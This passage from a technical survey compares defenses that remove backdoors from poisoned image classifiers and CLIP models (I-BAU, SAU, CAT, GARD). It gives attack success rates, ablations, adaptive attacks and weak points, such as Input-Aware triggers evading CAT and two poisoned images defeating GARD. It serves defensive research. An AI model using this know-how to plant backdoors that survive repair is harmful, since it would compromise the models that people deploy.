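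With only 100 clean images, I-BAU reduced the ASR of a Trojan watermark from 99.96% to 4.0%, though clean accuracy fell from 84.9% to 76.9%. For linear classifiers, Zeng and colleagues partly explain why so few images can be enough. Their bound on the error for new images includes a term proportional to 1/√n, where n is the number of clean images. The corresponding term for separate perturbations of each image is larger by a factor of √d, where d is the number of input values. For CIFAR-10, this factor is about 55.

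Later tests were less favorable. Wei and colleagues gave I-BAU clean images equal to 5% of the training set and measured an average ASR of 15.3% on CIFAR-10 but 84.2% on Tiny ImageNet, where the ASR for BadNets was 98.3%. They argue that one shared perturbation can't represent triggers that vary from image to image. That may be true, but it doesn't explain the failure against BadNets, which uses the same trigger in every image.

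Results for repair methods are often this uneven. In *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition*, Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2024) benchmarked sixteen methods in 122,236 experiments. They found that performance varied considerably between settings and that most newer methods were not substantially better than two early ones.

### Examples that fool both networks

Wei and colleagues also repair a finished network with clean images, but they return to a separate perturbation for each image. Their bound on the ASR is loose because most adversarial examples have nothing to do with the backdoor. They tighten it by comparing the repaired network with the original poisoned one. If a triggered frog that fooled the poisoned network still fools the repaired one, both networks classify it as "bird". For images on which the trigger originally worked, the repair therefore only has to remove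 adversarial examples that both networks assign to the same wrong class.

Shared adversarial unlearning (SAU) begins with a copy of the poisoned network and repeats two steps on the clean images:

1. For each image, search for a perturbation that misleads both networks and makes their predicted probabilities as similar as possible.
2. Let ỹ be the poisoned network's answer on the perturbed image x̃. If ỹ is wrong, update the copy to reduce ℓ(f_θ(x), y) − log(1 − p_ỹ(x̃)), where p_ỹ is the probability that the copy gives to ỹ.

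The first term in step 2 preserves accuracy on the clean image. The second lowers the probability of "bird" on the perturbed frog without requiring the model to predict "frog". Wei and colleagues can therefore use a large L∞ budget of 0.2, more than six times the usual 8/255. When they instead required the correct label on every perturbed image, clean accuracy on Tiny ImageNet fell to 37.2%, compared with 50.6% for SAU.

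The table gives SAU's results with 10% of the data poisoned. The last column is the share of triggered images that the repaired network labels correctly.

| Dataset | Attack | Clean accuracy | ASR | Triggered images correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | BadNets | 91.3% → 89.3% | 95.0% → 1.5% | 88.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | Blended | 93.5% → 91.0% | 99.9% → 6.1% | 64.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | SIG | 84.5% → 88.6% | 98.3% → 1.7% | 58.0% |
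| Tiny ImageNet | BadNets | 56.2% → 51.5% | 100% → 0.5% | 51.2% |
| Tiny ImageNet | Blended | 56.0% → 50.3% | 99.7% → 0.1% | 25.3% |

The repaired network classifies images with patch triggers almost as well as clean ones, but it often gives a wrong answer other than the attacker's when the trigger covers the whole image. Such errors are expected because any different answer satisfies the training objective, although a strong overlay also makes images harder to recognize. They might still be enough for an attacker who only wants a stop sign misread.

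SAU tolerates much heavier poisoning than spatial training. With half of CIFAR-10 poisoned, it lowered the BadNets ASR from 98.4% to 2.3%. It also repaired a network that had undergone L∞ adversarial training on poisoned data, reducing the BadNets ASR from 93.5% to 2.4% with no real loss of accuracy. When SAU's clean images were computer-generated ones resembling CIFAR-10 instead of real photographs, the ASR was 1.0% and clean accuracy was 88.3%.

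The ASR bound doesn't explain how SAU removes patches that exceed its budget. Wei and colleagues suggest that some shared adversarial examples have the same effect inside the network as the trigger. In one illustration, the internal representation of a triggered image was about half as far from a shared example as from an unshared one.

### Replacing pixel changes with warps

Wei and colleagues then changed the kind of perturbation in SAU. One version used the flow-field attack with Gao and colleagues' settings. Another used L1, L2, L∞ or spatial perturbations, selected at random for each batch. SSBA is an attack that hides a different faint pattern in each image.

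| Dataset | Attack | No defense | L∞ | Spatial | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | BadNets | 95.03% | 1.53% | 0.97% | 0.67% |
| CIFAR-10 | SSBA | 97.86% | 1.79% | 4.43% | 0.81% |
| CIFAR-10 | WaNet | 89.73% | 1.02% | 4.34% | 0.66% |
| Tiny ImageNet | BadNets | 100% | 0.53% | 99.81% | 0.49% |
| Tiny ImageNet | SSBA | 97.71% | 0.11% | 79.72% | 0.05% |
| Tiny ImageNet | WaNet | 99.49% | 85.75% | 0.70% | 0.15% |

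On Tiny ImageNet, pixel changes removed the BadNets patch backdoor and warps left it intact, the reverse of the results from training on poisoned data. This supports the idea that spatial training works by damaging the trigger on the poisoned images, because here the defender has only clean images and there is no trigger to damage. The CIFAR-10 result fits this explanation less well, since warping clean images did remove BadNets there. Fine-tuning on clean images may have been enough by itself on the easier dataset, but the comparison has no control without perturbations to test this.

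WaNet shows the opposite pattern on Tiny ImageNet. The largest pixel change from its warp averages 0.348 of the pixel scale, well beyond the L∞ budget, but a spatial search can produce similar changes. On CIFAR-10 the average is 0.172, within the budget, and L∞ perturbations worked. Trigger size alone doesn't determine whether they work, though, because they removed SSBA on both datasets even though it exceeds the budget on each.

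The random choice gave the lowest ASR in every row but lowered accuracy by one to four points more than L∞ alone. Picking one perturbation per batch is safer here than on poisoned data, because no batch contains the trigger.

### An outside test of CAT

In one later paper, Wei and colleagues used CAT as a baseline. They got the code from Gao and colleagues and ran it on CIFAR-10 with the recommended settings.

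| Attack | Poison rate | No defense | CAT | SAU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 1% | 74.73% | 2.50% | 0.94% |
| SSBA | 1% | 73.44% | 3.07% | 0.79% |
| WaNet | 1% | 12.63% | 2.68% | 1.23% |
| Input-Aware | 1% | 79.18% | 72.48% | 3.63% |
| BadNets | 10% | 95.03% | 92.49% | 1.53% |
| SSBA | 10% | 97.8% | 28.29% | 1.79% |
| WaNet | 10% | 89.73% | 4.87% | 1.02% |
| Input-Aware | 10% | 98.26% | 96.81% | 1.27% |

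At a 1% poison rate, CAT reduced the success rate of BadNets to about the model's ordinary error rate. This is the closest result to an independent replication of the claim that warping stops patch triggers, although it tests the combination rather than spatial training alone. At a 10% poison rate, CAT barely weakened the backdoor, whereas Gao and colleagues reported only a partial failure.

CAT hardly affected Input-Aware at either rate, which makes this attack a new weak point. Dunnett and colleagues describe its triggers as local patterns like those of BadNets, but whose position and size can vary between images. A defense that works against small fixed patches may therefore not work against patches in general.

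CAT's clean accuracy was about 75%, while SAU's was about 91%. CAT's preprint reported 81.6%, and the drop is probably because the recommended budgets are now twice as large. The comparison favors SAU because it had clean images and CAT did not, and Wei and colleagues say the two kinds of defense are not comparable.

### An artificial patch and a whole-image perturbation

*GARD* (November 2026) applies the idea to CLIP, a model that learns to place images near their matching captions in a shared space. A backdoor in such a model moves any triggered image toward the attacker's caption, for example one about mushrooms. The defender needs the backdoored model and 20,000 clean labeled images, but not the poisoned data, the trigger or the target.

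GARD makes two altered copies of each clean image x. If f(x) is the model's representation of the image and sim is cosine similarity, the whole-image copy uses

δ* = argmax over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of 1 − sim( f(x + δ), f(x) )

with ε = 8/255. The other copy uses

p* = argmax over p of 1 − sim( f(P(x, p)), f(x) )

where P pastes the patch p, 32×32 pixels in size, into the center of the image. The pixels of p can take any value. Both searches move the representation as far as possible without aiming at any class. GARD then trains the model to bring both representations back to f(x) while keeping clean images matched to their captions.

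An initial experiment tested whether these searches find the backdoor. BadCLIP's trigger is an optimized 16×16 patch in the bottom right corner, and BadVision's is an optimized faint pattern over the whole image. On the BadCLIP model, the central patch raised the target's probability by 3.43 percentage points and the whole-image perturbation raised it by 0.11. On the BadVision model, the patch raised it by 0.03 points and the whole-image perturbation by 30.61. The central patch therefore exposed BadCLIP's trigger even though the two differ in size and position.

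The next table gives the ASR for one CLIP model (ViT-B/32). Plain fine-tuning used the same 20,000 images.

| Attack | Trigger | No defense | Plain fine-tuning | GARD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 16×16 yellow patch | 99.92% | 99.73% | 0.10% |
| BadEncoder | 40×40 white patch | 99.38% | 5.01% | 0.05% |
| BadCLIP | Optimized 16×16 patch | 99.94% | 99.91% | 0.82% |
| Blended | Faint overlay | 99.86% | 90.11% | 0.01% |
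| SIG | Wave | 99.55% | 93.22% | 0.88% |
| BadVision | Optimized faint pattern | 99.56% | 82.89% | 0.63% |

Clean accuracy changed by less than three points in every case. On a second model, RN50, the ASR was again below 1% for all six attacks, but clean accuracy fell by up to about six points.

The ablation removed each part in turn.

| Training | ASR, BadCLIP | ASR, BadVision |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images and captions only | 99.90% | 73.87% |
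| With the patch only | 0.31% | 36.63% |
| With the whole-image perturbation only | 99.84% | 0.97% |
| With both | 0.82% | 0.63% |

Like CAT, GARD uses different perturbations for different types of trigger. CAT handles patches by warping whatever patch is in the training image, while GARD pastes an artificial patch into an image that has none. A large patch of one color is therefore no obstacle for GARD, whose BadNets trigger is such a patch, but it is likely a weakness of CAT.

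The artificial patch has to be large enough. At 16×16 pixels, the size of BadCLIP's trigger, it left an ASR of 6.64%, while every size from 24×24 up brought the ASR below 1%. Optimized patches worked in GARD but failed in Geiping and colleagues' experiments. This may be because GARD searches a network that already contains the backdoor and no longer trains on the poison, whereas the earlier method had to compete with the poison throughout training. GARD's ablation doesn't include random patches, so it can't show whether the optimization is necessary.

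*GARD* also tests two adaptive attacks. In one, the attacker repeatedly simulates the repair while planting the backdoor and tries to make the backdoor survive it. In the other, the attacker trains the model to be insensitive to GARD's two searches. GARD reduced the ASR below 1% against both attacks, for both BadCLIP and BadVision. The simulated repair lasted only two updates, while the real one made ten passes through the data, so an attacker who simulated a longer repair might do better.

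### How clean the clean images must be

The repair methods look better than spatial training on almost every measure, but they rely on clean images, which a person with only a scraped dataset may not have. *GARD* reports that with 1,000 clean images instead of 20,000, the attack success rate after repair was 14.6% for BadCLIP and 87.6% for BadVision. The clean images don't have to include the target class, since removing all 20 images of it did no harm.

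Contamination did far more damage. The next test added BadCLIP images with the attacker's label to the 20,000 clean ones.

| Poisoned images added | ASR after repair |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.82% |
| 1 | 19.03% |
| 2 | 68.68% |
| 5 | 83.08% |
| 20 | 98.80% |

Two poisoned images in 20,000 were enough to defeat GARD most of the time, and clean accuracy stayed near 60%, so it did not reveal the failure. Spatial training, by contrast, removed a clean-label patch backdoor from a dataset with 250 poisoned images in 50,000. A defender who draws the "clean" set from the same source as the training data, without checking every image, may therefore be worse off with GARD than with a method designed for poisoned data.
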